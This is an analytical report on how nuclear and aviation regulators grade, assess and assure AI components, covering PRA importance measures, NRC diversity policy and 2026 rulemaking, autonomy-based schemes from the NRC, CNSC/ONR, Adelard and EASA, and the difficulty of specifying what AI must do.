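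Suppose the plant replaces the conventional start signal, which fails once in a thousand demands, with a trained network that recognises a loss of feedwater from the pattern of sensor readings. If the network is as reliable as the old signal, nothing changes. The other rows of the table show the effect of a less reliable network.

| p | CDF per year | Increase in CDF | Fussell-Vesely | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
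| 0.001 | 1.000 × 10⁻⁵ | None | 0.005 | 6.0 |
| 0.02 | 1.095 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.091 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.495 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.95 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.33 | 4.0 |

RAW hardly changes with p and stays above 2 until p passes 0.4, so an analyst who knew only that the network works at least six times in ten could classify it as safety-significant. The ranking depends instead on how often the plant loses feedwater and how good the backup is.

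Fussell-Vesely, by contrast, rises eighteenfold between the first two rows and falls if the supplier claims a better network. At a claimed p of 0.0001 it would be 0.0005, a tenth of the threshold. Someone who sorted AI components by Fussell-Vesely alone would give the least scrutiny to those whose suppliers made the boldest claims.

Whether the change is acceptable depends heavily on p, because the increase in CDF is almost proportional to it. At p = 0.02, the increase falls just inside the NRC's lowest band. It exceeds 10⁻⁶, the top of that band, when p is above about 0.021, and 10⁻⁵ when p is above about 0.2. The NRC would not normally consider a change that increases CDF by more than 10⁻⁵. So a plant can decide how closely to check an AI component without knowing p well, but it cannot show that the component's risk is acceptable without at least an upper limit on p. Whether anyone can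 establish such a limit for a trained network depends on what testing can prove about rare failures.

The ranking is also limited because B covers only the failures in the model, and this model contains only one, in which the network fails to act when it should. A network might also start the pumps when they are not needed, or send a stream of contradictory commands. Those failures contribute nothing to RAW unless analysts include them in the tree.

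### Putting software into the model

There is no recognised measure of software reliability, so analysts have often either left software out of their PRAs, in effect assuming that it never fails, or added a single event in which a fault disables every channel at once. They usually set that event's probability by judgement. In 1997, a committee of the US National Research Council urged the NRC to have PRAs include the effect of software failure.

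Any value of p for software applies only to the kind of demand it was estimated for. A network might detect a simple loss of feedwater 999 times in 1,000 but miss half of the feedwater losses that follow an earthquake, when several sensors are giving odd readings. The earthquake paths in the PRA would need their own value of p, which an average from routine tests would badly understate. Pumps also perform worse in earthquakes, but engineers can measure the effect by testing a pump on a shaking table.

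The simplest method for analyzing shared hardware failures is the one used above for the two pumps. Analysts often call the fraction of failures that are shared the beta factor, and estimate it from records of past events.

Applying this calculation to the network shows that the risk depends heavily on the backup's independence. Suppose that the backup, instead of having its own sensors as the example assumed, shares some pressure transmitters with the network, and that one in twenty of the network's failures comes from a bad reading that also stops the backup. Even if p is exactly 0.001, the frequency of core damage by this route is then 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. That is fifty times the original contribution, and a bigger increase than would result from a network twenty times less reliable. If the network is also twenty times less reliable (p = 0.02), the frequency is 5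 × 10⁻⁵ per year, five times the level above which the NRC does not normally consider a change.

### The policy on diversity in digital systems

The NRC decided early on not to rely on such estimates for digital protection systems. Its 1993 policy required applicants to assume that a software fault disabled the whole system, examine each accident in the plant's safety analysis on that assumption, and provide a different means of protection wherever the result was unacceptable. The policy was robust because it did not depend on how likely the fault was, but plant owners complained that it held back digital upgrades to equipment of modest importance.

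The NRC has since graded the assessment of defence in depth and diversity in two steps. The 2021 revision of its review guidance, Branch Technical Position 7-19, based the depth of the assessment on whether a system is safety-related and whether it is safety-significant, the same two distinctions used in 10 CFR 50.69. A system that is both needs a full assessment, while a qualitative one can be enough for a system with only one of these properties. In August 2022 the NRC staff proposed in SECY-22-0076 that applicants be allowed to use risk information as well. The Commission approved the proposal with changes in May 2023, and the 2024 revision of the guidance implemented it.

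Under the expanded policy, an applicant can show that a shared digital failure is not risk-significant, or that design measures other than diversity prevent or limit it. The justification must be stronger for failures that matter more. If a failure is risk-significant and the other measures are not convincing, the plant still needs a diverse means of protection, which may be a system that is not safety-related or an operator with enough time to act. The main control room must also have independent displays and controls for the critical safety functions.

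The guidance allows a test of risk significance that suits AI unusually well because analysts don't have to estimate how likely the shared failure is. They set its probability to 1 and calculate the increases in CDF and LERF. The failure does not count as risk-significant if CDF rises by less than 10⁻⁶ per year and LERF by less than 10⁻⁷ per year. Applicants who cannot pass this test may use a lower probability, but they have to justify it as conservative.

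In the feedwater example, setting p to 1 raises CDF by about 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the network fails the test by a factor of fifty. It would pass if the backup failed less than once in 50,000 demands. Earlier editions of IEC 61226 limited reliability claims to one failure in 10,000 demands, so one computerised backup would not be enough.

It is less clear what would count as diversity between two AI systems. The NRC's main technical reference on diversity, a 1994 report called NUREG/CR-6303, lists six kinds: differences in design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. Two networks could differ in most of these ways and still have been trained on the same simulated accidents, so an error in the simulator would affect both. An assessor could count differences in training data under one of the six kinds, but the list was made for programs that people write. It is much easier to argue that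 a conventional trip on a simple pressure limit is diverse from an AI system.

### Final rules and proposals in 2026

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directed the US NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, in part by setting "determinate and data-backed thresholds" to focus safety assessments on credible, realistic risks. The final rules were due within 18 months, but in early December 2026 much of the revision most relevant to grading was still a proposal.

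| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | Final, in force since 29 April | Adds an optional, risk-informed route to a reactor licence |
| Use of federal test data | Final, October | Lets applicants use evidence from government demonstration reactors |
| Role of the NRC's advisory committee | Direct final rule, open for comment until 17 December | Limits its reviews to novel and safety-significant matters |
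| Reactor licensing package | Proposed in July | Sets event thresholds, lets owners use PRA to approve some changes, grades quality assurance |
| Second reactor package | Proposed in September | Grades earthquake requirements, among many other changes |
| Microreactor framework | Proposed in April | Matches requirements to the hazard of very small reactors |

The origins of Part 53 predate the order, because it responds to the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act. The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors; Correction* (2026) gives Part 53's publication date as 30 March. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that the older licensing routes, Parts 50 and 52, remain available. Those were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so a company with a molten-salt design has to request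 many exemptions under them. Part 53 lets designers use risk analysis to work out which requirements their plant needs. NEI Magazine reports that NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by perhaps half.

If the PRA helps determine which systems a design needs, a wrong failure probability for a machine-learning component could distort the design itself. Under the older rules, the error would mostly affect later decisions about treatment.

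The rule on federal test data is narrower. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026) describes it as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. Applicants must identify differences between the demonstration reactor and their own that could affect safety. An applicant reusing test results for a learned controller would presumably also have to identify such differences in sensors and operating range.

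#### Thresholds for events

The July package would sort accidents by how often their initiating events are expected to occur. The draft thresholds appear in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the independent experts who advise the Commission. Events expected at least once in 10,000 years would be design basis events, which applicants would have to analyse with traditional conservative methods. For events expected between once in 10,000 years and once in a million years, applicants could use realistic methods and rely on equipment that is not safety-related. They would not have to analyse rarer events unless another regulation required it.

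Applicants would compare the upper end of the estimate, at 95 per cent confidence, with the thresholds, which is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty. If the best estimate for an event is once in 30,000 years but the data cannot rule out once in 5,000, the event goes in the stricter group.

An AI protection system would not affect this sorting, because a loss of feedwater is a design basis event however well the plant responds to it. Some designers of advanced reactors already use a method from the Licensing Modernization Project that sorts whole event sequences instead, so the network's reliability can change the result. Loss of feedwater followed by failure of the start signal has a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year at p = 0.001, which is below the method's dividing line of 10⁻⁴, but 10⁻³ at p = 0.02, which is above it. The method also uses the term "design basis event" differently, and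 the ACRS warned that the two uses could cause confusion.

A learned controller is a different case because its mistakes can start an accident. To place the resulting event in the right group under either method, its owner would need a failure frequency with a confidence limit.

#### Approving changes by calculation

Under 10 CFR 50.59, plant owners may already make some changes without NRC approval if the changes cause no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of equipment malfunctions. Owners now judge this mostly by engineering argument, but the July proposal would let them use a PRA instead. According to the ACRS, the draft limits would require a change to increase CDF by less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year and LERF by less than 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year, with total CDF below 10⁻⁴ per year and total LERF below 10⁻⁵ per year.

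These limits are half the lowest band in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which is reasonable for decisions the NRC doesn't review beforehand. In the feedwater example, a network with p = 0.02 would exceed the CDF limit by almost a factor of two. The largest p that would pass is about 0.011.

Other safeguards in the proposal would probably stop an owner from installing that network based on a calculation alone. According to the NRC's description, the PRA must fully cover the proposed change, and the agency must have accepted the PRA model in an earlier application. A PRA that does not include the network's failure as an event would not qualify. All the other tests in 10 CFR 50.59 would still apply. One of them requires NRC approval if a change could make important equipment malfunction with a result the safety analysis has not considered, and installing a trained network would almost certainly raise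 that question.

The ACRS supported the change but noted that owners would have to document how they had maintained defence in depth and safety margins, while the draft guidance gives them few criteria for deciding whether they had. At present NRC staff check such judgements when they review an application. The committee recommended that early inspections of self-approved changes concentrate on these judgements. It also acknowledged concerns about the quality of PRAs, but said decades of peer review had shown that they can be managed. That answer is persuasive for pumps and pipes, but nobody knows how to measure the failure probability of software, and peer reviewers cannot supply it.

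A related proposal concerns the computer models used in safety analysis. Today an owner often needs approval for each new method it adopts. Under the proposed 10 CFR 50.221, the NRC could instead approve the owner's programme for checking models, after which the owner could change methods within it. Learned models that imitate slow physics simulations could be adopted this way, and the ACRS suggested that the guidance should say explicitly that it covers digital twins and PRAs. Approving a process instead of a product resembles the argument behind integrity levels, but the argument is stronger here because the programme must include validation and an uncertainty estimate for each intended use, which provide some evidence about the finished model.

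#### For and against the overhaul

Supporters argue that the old rules make engineers spend effort on the wrong things. *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, as saying that the July package "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The NRC puts the savings to itself and industry at $1.86 billion before discounting. Nieh made a similar case for the September package, which *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes as taking a graded approach to earthquake design. There is also a safety argument, since engineers who spend less time on trivial valves have more time for the equipment that contributes most to CDF.

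Some of the criticism comes from people who want the reforms to succeed. In the *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, Judi Greenwald, president of the advocacy group Nuclear Innovation Alliance, welcomed much of the work but asked for guardrails and urged the NRC to publish what its staff send to the Commission and to check that the new rules work together. The ACRS also worried about whether the rules would work together, because so many were changing so quickly, and warned that removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new vulnerabilities.

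Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected to the order itself when Trump signed it, arguing that it would compromise the NRC's independence and make a serious accident more likely. That independence matters for risk-informed grading because a PRA leaves a good deal to judgement. The fewer prescriptive rules there are to supplement the PRA, the more safety depends on a reviewer who is free to reject an optimistic risk estimate.

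The advisory committee is one such reviewer. In November the NRC issued a rule to focus the committee's work on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsed the change. The rule is a direct final one, which agencies normally withdraw if they receive significant objections, and comments close on 17 December (Gayed, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, 2026). An AI protection system would surely still count as novel, but the committee might not review an AI adviser that is not safety-related.

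The quality assurance part of the July package could also fail to cover advisers of that kind. The proposed Appendix T is a voluntary, graded alternative to the quality rules of 1970, open to plants that repeat an earlier design. It includes software requirements, which the old rules did not spell out. But the ACRS found that for digital control systems the software quality requirement covers only safety functions under design basis conditions. It would not apply to digital equipment that is safety-significant but not safety-related, the counterpart of RISC-2.

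## Grading schemes written for AI

Grading schemes written for AI are more likely than general equipment rules to cover an advisory AI system that is not safety-related, because most of them consider not only the consequences of failure but also how much the AI decides or how easily a human can check it. None of the nuclear schemes is binding, and the main aviation scheme is still a proposal.

### Autonomy levels and the four regions

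The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which appeared in May 2023, has five "notional" levels.

| Level | Who decides | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | Not applicable | Nothing |
| 1: Insight | A human, with a machine's assistance | Optimisation, guidance or business automation that would not affect plant safety, security or control |
| 2: Collaboration | A human, with a machine's recommendations | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control, which a human vets and carries out |
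| 3: Operation | A machine, under human supervision | Makes decisions and conducts operations that could affect safety, security or control |
| 4: Fully autonomous | A machine alone | Operates, controls and adapts without relying on human intervention or oversight |

The NRC reasons that AI at higher levels relies less on human oversight and therefore "may require greater regulatory scrutiny", but it sets no requirements for any level.

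The scale measures autonomy, which the NRC distinguishes from automation. A conventional trip acts without operator action, but it counts as automation because it follows a rule that engineers wrote in advance. In an autonomous system, training on data determines what the system does and when. A plant whose protection system is entirely automatic can therefore be at Level 0.

The levels also mix autonomy with consequence. A diagnostic program that advises on office heating is at Level 1, while the same program advising on emergency pumps is at Level 2, although the human has the same control in both cases. An owner could therefore get a lower level by arguing that the advice is harmless, without giving anyone more power to check it.

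In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and its British and American counterparts, ONR and NRC, published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It puts the significance of a failure and the AI's autonomy on separate axes, which gives four regions.

| | Insight or collaboration | Operation or full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety or security | Region one: the owner may have more flexibility in deployment | Region two: the owner must maintain the model, prevent its performance from degrading and control changes |
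| Failure could have a significant effect | Region three: a robust process must verify outputs before anyone acts on them | Region four: the AI must work properly, or more robust equipment must mitigate its failure |

Region three includes tools that help to design or maintain safety systems, and region four includes AI-optimised control and protection algorithms. The regulators distinguish the two regions mainly by how long a human would need to check an output. A human might be able to check a region-four output in principle, but not within a reasonable time limit.

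The regulators do not claim that this chart quantifies risk, and they state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. They warn that AI in the upper row can raise risk indirectly, for example if a tool that reduces turbine maintenance causes more reactor trips. In the lower row, some failures may be so serious that an owner would find it very hard to justify using AI. In other cases, the benefit may outweigh the risk, such as when a robot handles radioactive material in a sealed glove box so that workers avoid the radiation dose.

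For an AI adviser in a control room, the CNSC, ONR and NRC would expect the owner to start from existing standards on control rooms, software and classification. A gap analysis would then show which features of the AI those standards do not cover, and the owner would propose ways to manage the remaining risk.

### Detectability in place of frequency

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a set of proposals the consultancy wrote for ONR, builds on the four regions. It first rates risk by autonomy alone. AI that informs or advises is low risk, AI with limited control is medium risk, and fully autonomous AI is high risk. Adelard treats these ratings as relative and cautions that advisory AI could still pose a high risk if it might mislead operators about critical decisions.

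A second table crosses the effect of a failure on safety functions with how easily someone or something would detect it.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect (safety-related) | Significant effect (safety-critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failures | Low | Medium | High |

A failure is detectable if conventional monitors or a human overseer would easily notice it, at once or soon afterwards. It is undetectable if finding it would take in-depth analysis, or if the output is plausible but wrong. Such a failure would probably go unnoticed until it began to harm other plant systems. The rating indicates how trustworthy the AI has to be. An owner who claims that an AI belongs in the first column must show that it cannot interfere with the safety functions.

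Adelard leaves out the frequency of failure because it may be very hard to determine. Its example is a failure on an out-of-distribution input, an input unlike the model's training and test data. Ordinary tests reveal little about such inputs because the test data contain few or none. Any estimate could also become outdated if retraining on operating data makes these failures rarer.

Engineers have long considered severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection together. In one common form of failure mode and effects analysis, they score each failure on all three and multiply the scores. Adelard in effect keeps severity and detection, but still relies partly on probability, because calling a failure "detectable" amounts to judging that monitors or operators will rarely miss it. That judgement can also be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

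#### Four stages of deployment

Adelard proposes that plants deploy simpler, less critical systems first and use the experience to assess harder ones. Researchers would work on all four stages at the same time.

| Stage | Why the risk may be acceptable | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal safety risk | The AI does not interfere with safety functions | Maintenance predictions, grouping of alarms, a chat assistant for operators or designers |
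| 2. Safety-related and possible to bound | Guards and monitors are very likely to contain a failure | A controller with hard output limits; an AI trip with a conventional or human backup |
| 3. Safety-related and difficult to bound | The consequences are tolerable, for instance because the system has a safe state | A deep neural network whose decisions a simpler, more explainable model can veto |
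| 4. Constrained and safety-critical | Restrictions on the AI and an ALARP argument justify its use | AI that may act only under effective human supervision |

ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is the British duty to keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An ALARP argument for stage 4 would be hard to make, because restrictions strict enough to make the AI safe may also remove its advantage over conventional equipment.

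The chat assistant seems out of place in stage 1, because Adelard's own caution about misleading advice would apply once operators consulted it during an emergency. It belongs there only if the owner can show that operators will not use it for decisions that affect a safety function, which depends more on their habits than on the software.

Adelard expects regulators to accept the first AI components for low-integrity uses during a phase lasting one to five years. It places critical uses, such as AI in control rooms, in a phase of three to ten years. It judges that the British nuclear industry is still beginning the preparatory work, and notes that the pace will depend on how much the industry wants to use AI.

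#### Bands for risk but not for difficulty

Adelard uses low, medium and high bands for risk but argues against discrete levels for how difficult an AI system is to assure. That difficulty depends on how well assessors can understand, explain and test the particular model. Research is moving quickly, so a system that current techniques can barely assess might be manageable in a few years.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different things. The harm a wrong valve command could do depends mainly on the plant, which changes slowly. Whether anyone can show that a network will avoid that command depends on the network and the available techniques. If a standards committee spent three years defining a class of "hardest to assure" AI, half the systems in that class might no longer belong there by the time it finished.

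The same objection applies to the technology classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469, although a system can change class once somebody identifies suitable methods. It applies less strongly to Adelard's own detectability axis, where a better monitor could move a component from the lower row of the table to the upper one without any change to the plant.

### Control handover in small reactors

Small modular reactors are compact designs that rely more than older plants on natural processes, such as gravity and convection, for safety. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), from the engineering firm Mott MacDonald, considered how far owners could automate these reactors. Their paper for the 2025 European Safety and Reliability conference (ESREL), *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, argued that the essential test of high automation is whether control can pass between human and AI at an acceptable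 risk.

Their scale has five levels:

1. Manual control, in which the human monitors, decides and acts.
2. Decision support, in which alarms, displays and trend analysis help the human decide.
3. Shared control, in which the human can override the machine and must step in on defined triggers, such as a breach of a safety margin.
4. Supervisory control, in which the machine runs the process under constant human supervision.
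5. Full automation, in which the machine is the only decision-maker.

The criterion applies at Levels 3 and 4, where control can be transferred. Mascherona and colleagues rule out Level 5 for nuclear plants. They define the hazard as an inadequate transfer of responsibility, in either direction, that leads to a loss of control over radiation or radioactive material.

To find out how this could happen, they used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts list the actions each controller can take and look for conditions in which taking, omitting or mistiming an action would be dangerous. For example, the machine might request help too late or fail to take over from an incapacitated operator. The operator might take over without understanding the state of the reactor, or hand control to the machine despite signs that it is faulty.

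Meeting the criterion takes up to four steps. The owner identifies what could cause a bad handover, applies recognised good practice to those causes, and adds margins and further layers of defence against unidentified causes. If necessary, the owner then includes the control function in a PRA to show that the remaining risk is tolerable.

In the paper's example from a working plant, operators at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010 did not properly complete a switch of the control rods from automatic to manual control, and reactor power rose excessively within about 40 seconds. The case shows that handover can be dangerous even without AI. Mascherona and colleagues did not measure how often handovers go wrong or apply the method to a real plant, so they provide a list of things to design against but no estimate of the risk.

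### Aviation's levels and its cap

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also grades AI by its relationship with the user. The sublevels below come from its March 2024 concept paper. Level 0 was added later, and its description comes from a conference paper by EASA (2026).

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without direct user interaction or any link to decision-making |
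| 1A | Augments the user's abilities |
| 1B | Helps the user choose decisions and actions |
| 2A | Cooperates with the user, and can select and carry out actions |
| 2B | Collaborates with the user, and can select and carry out actions |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a human as safeguard |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision |

At Level 1 the user makes every decision and takes every action. At Level 2 the AI can act, but the user oversees it fully and can override it at any time. At Level 3 the AI has full authority, and the user monitors it remotely or is not involved.

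EASA assesses criticality separately, using aviation's existing assurance levels, and limits how critical an AI component can be. For supervised learning, it will at first refuse AI components containing items at the two most critical aircraft levels, A and B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. EASA's reason is that there are no accepted ways yet to meet some of the hardest objectives at the top levels. This limit makes its scheme stricter than Adelard's, in which a "high" rating requires more trustworthiness but does not by itself exclude the AI.

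EASA's rules for AI are not yet final. EASA published its first proposed regulation on 10 November 2025, covering AI that assists people or works with them. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning.

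EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposed regulation classifies AI by its level of authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, cautioned against any framework that might appear to give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. EASA wrote in its conference paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and it ties assurance effort to both the safety risk and how much people rely on the AI.

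### Three AI components under each scheme

Suppose a plant wants to install the following:

- An emergency adviser tells operators what has caused an accident and which step to take next. Its advice can be plausible but wrong, and operators have only a few minutes to act.
- An anomaly detector listens to pumps and alerts the control room. It has no safety function, but it raises many false alarms.
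- A learned controller adjusts feedwater flow. Conventional equipment prevents its commands from going outside hard limits.

The regulators have not graded these examples. The table applies the wording of each scheme to them.

| Scheme | Emergency adviser | Anomaly detector | Controller with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC levels | 2 | 1 | 3 or 4 |
| CNSC, ONR and NRC regions | Three by autonomy, four by time to verify | One | Two or four |
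| Adelard, autonomy | Low | Low | Medium |
| Adelard, effect and detectability | High | Low | Low, or medium if errors within the limits go unnoticed |
| Mascherona and colleagues | Level 2, where the handover criterion does not apply | Level 2, where it does not apply | Level 3 or 4, where it applies |
| EASA levels | 1B | 1A | 2A or 2B under full oversight, otherwise 3A or 3B |

The schemes differ most in how they rank the adviser and the controller. Every scale based on autonomy ranks the controller higher because it acts, while the adviser only recommends. Adelard's second table reverses that order because a limit constrains the controller's worst errors, whereas an operator convinced by the adviser's wrong diagnosis may misuse the emergency pumps. An assessor who used only Adelard's first table would therefore spend more effort on the controller, even though it is less dangerous.

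It is unclear which of the four regions the adviser belongs in, because a system with little autonomy usually leaves people time to verify its output, but in an emergency it may not. A maintenance engineer can take a week to check a recommendation, whereas an operator with three minutes has formal authority to reject the advice but little chance of finding out whether it is wrong. Since the regulators describe time as the key distinction, placing the adviser in region four fits their reasoning better than classifying it by the axis label.

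Their grade for the controller depends on whether the assessor judges the significance of a failure before or after accounting for the limits. Without the limits, a wrong command might starve the steam generators of water, which suggests region four. With them, the effect may be small enough for region two. Adelard explicitly counts the limits, which is reasonable if somebody checks them as strictly as the original hazard required. If the assessor lowers the AI's grade because of a guard and the guard's grade because it is simple, neither is checked strictly enough for the hazard.

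The adviser would probably exceed EASA's cap. Despite its low autonomy level, it would need assurance level A if bad advice could contribute to a catastrophe. The cap thus partly serves the purpose that detectability serves for Adelard, but it does not distinguish an adviser whose mistakes are obvious from one whose mistakes are convincing.

All the schemes give the anomaly detector a low grade, but their agreement may be misleading. Suppose the detector checks 200 pumps every hour and is wrong in one check out of a thousand. It will raise about five false alarms a day, or 144 in a 30-day month. If one pump a month is failing, operators will see 144 false alarms for each true one, and may start to ignore the detector or miss something more important while dealing with its false alarms. Adelard recognises in its text that frequent false positives can stress operators and increase risk, but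 its table has no axis for them.

Frequency is the missing axis, and Adelard's reason for omitting it does not apply to false alarms. It is hard to estimate how often a network will fail on inputs unlike any it has processed, but a month's trial would measure the false-alarm rate well. A grading scheme could therefore use frequency for common, countable errors and omit it for rare ones.

### Whether less autonomy means less risk

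Most of the schemes assume that risk rises with autonomy. A good argument for this is that a human who checks the AI's output can reject some of its mistakes. But the human can also reject correct outputs, so the benefit of checking depends on how often each happens.

Let q be the probability that the AI chooses a wrong action, h the probability that the operator accepts a wrong action, and w the probability that the operator wrongly overrides a correct one. If a wrongful override is as harmful as a wrong action, the probability of failure with a human check is:

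P = q·h + (1 − q)·w

Without the check it is simply q. The human therefore reduces the risk only if:

w < q(1 − h) / (1 − q)

If the AI is wrong once in 50 times and operators accept half of its mistakes, their check helps as long as they wrongly override fewer than about 1 per cent of its correct actions. If the AI is wrong only once in a thousand times, that limit falls to about 0.05 per cent, which would be hard for tired people in a noisy control room to meet.

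This seems to favour autonomy for accurate systems, but only if q is known. If the AI turns out to be wrong one time in five in a real emergency, a human check helps even when operators wrongly override 12 per cent of correct actions. The check is therefore partly a safeguard against a bad estimate of q, and it is most useful for the networks whose failure rates are least certain. It is much less useful if h is close to 1, as it may be when the advice sounds authoritative and time is short.

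Comparisons between different systems support the premise even less. If the emergency adviser is wrong once in 50 uses and operators follow half of its bad advice, a wrong action results once in 100 uses. Suppose the learned controller issues a dangerous command just as often, but its hard limits stop all but one in a thousand of these commands. A dangerous command then gets through once in 50,000 uses. The adviser's errors therefore take effect 500 times as often, even though it controls nothing.

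The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 shows that misleading information can do serious harm even when the system providing it cannot act on its own. Emergency cooling started automatically, as it should have. The operators, who had the authority to override it, cut it back because their instruments led them to believe that the reactor had too much water, and part of the core melted.

Shared control adds the handover hazard that Mascherona and colleagues describe, which neither manual nor fully automatic control has in the same form. Reducing a system's autonomy from full to supervisory therefore adds both a human check and a handover that can fail. Which effect is larger depends on how much warning operators get and how ready they are to act.

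#### Under 5 per cent human intervention

The US Department of Energy has presented a much more ambitious idea of automation. According to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*, Rian Bahran, the department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, showed a slide at an IAEA symposium on AI in Vienna on 3 December 2025 that put human intervention at less than 5 per cent during normal operations in future AI-controlled plants. Bahran also said that digital twins, computer models that follow a plant's condition in real time, would recommend preventive action to operators. His mention of "humans in the loop" referred to AI tools for designing reactors, not to plant operation.

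Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told 404 Media that the figure was part of a concerted effort to move away from human involvement. She said this was unheard of in frameworks for other safety-critical systems, which typically emphasise meaningful human control. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who has worked with the IAEA and the NRC and who attended the talk, feared that small AI mistakes could cascade into a serious accident, and that people could lose the knowledge and safety culture they need to respond.

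Khlaaf was right about the usual emphasis on human control, but "unheard of" is an overstatement. EASA's 2024 paper already had a category for unsupervised AI, and the exploratory June 2026 draft considers operations in which the user may be remote or absent. However, EASA's cap would initially keep AI out of the most critical functions.

The 5 per cent figure is hard to assess because the article does not state what it is a percentage of. A conventional control system already makes most of the small adjustments in a reactor, so a plant could meet the target today if the figure counts individual control actions. If it counts decisions or staffed hours, the proposal is far more radical. The proposal could fall at Level 3 or Level 4 on the NRC's scale, depending on whether anyone supervises the AI between interventions.

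Guerra's concern about lost knowledge applies under either reading, because the figure covers only normal operations. Operators who rarely intervene during normal operations would get less practice for emergencies in which the AI hands control back to them. Simulator training could replace some of that practice. Adelard recommends that regulators develop and try out assurance techniques for AI with at most limited control before attempting full autonomy.

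## Behaviour that is hard to specify

A grading scheme determines how thoroughly an assessor should check an AI component, but the assessor also needs something to check it against. For ordinary equipment, this is the specification, which states what the component must do for every input it might receive. Verification checks that the component meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification is right. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats these as separate research problems for AI. Either can fail without the other. For example, if a reactor needs to trip at 165 bar but an engineer specifies 175, a program that trips at 175 passes verification and still endangers the plant.

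Trip rules are easy to specify. The rule "Shut down if pressure exceeds 165 bar in at least two of the four channels" determines the correct output for every set of readings. Because the code makes a simple comparison, testers can try 164.9 and 165.1 bar and be confident about the values they skipped.

A requirement to "detect abnormal plant behaviour" does not specify whether a pump that runs two degrees warm on a hot day is abnormal, or a valve that takes four seconds to close instead of three, or both at once. Experienced operators might agree on most such cases without being able to write down the rule they use. Regulators already have to think about such tasks. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that an international project on emerging technologies devoted its first cycle to AI that monitors nuclear plants in real time.

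### The argument from missing specifications

The difficulty amounts to a short argument:

1. Assurance checks a system against its specification.
2. Engineers choose AI for tasks where nobody can write a complete specification.
3. So assessors cannot complete the usual checks on AI.

Adelard supports the second step by pointing out that if someone could work out the right output for every input, they could probably program it without AI. It adds that analysts cannot list every way a component might fail if nobody has fully described correct behaviour. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report on discussions with British nuclear companies about two AI image-analysis systems, also finds that a risk assessment lacks a clear reference point when requirements are incomplete.

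The second step is true of many uses of AI but not all. Engineers sometimes train a network to imitate a physics calculation because the network is faster, and the calculation then specifies the right output for each input. In other tasks, a good answer is hard to find but easy to check. An AI might propose thousands of ways to arrange fuel in a core, and conventional programs could test each proposal against the safety limits. The argument is strongest for tasks of recognition and judgement, such as those of the anomaly detector and the emergency adviser in the previous section.

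Ordinary specifications can also be incomplete. The inquiry into the Ariane 5 failure found that the guidance unit's specification left out the new rocket's flight path. Once anyone had noticed that omission, however, engineers could have added the flight path and checked the code against it. The anomaly detector's specification would still be incomplete however many forgotten cases engineers added.

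Part of the problem is that safety requirements are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes. The paper proposes using large general-purpose AI models to draft formal requirements from these sources. The drafts would then be tested using consistency checks, experimental evidence and human review. This could expose contradictions between documents. It would help less with an operator's unwritten sense of what looks wrong, and reviewers would still have to notice what a draft had left out.

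### Specifying what must never happen

One reply to the argument is that engineers can specify forbidden outputs instead of the whole function. They may be unable to define the best feedwater flow at every moment, but they can require that the learned controller never cut the flow below 30 per cent while the reactor is above half power. An assessor can verify that rule completely, and simple equipment outside the network can enforce it.

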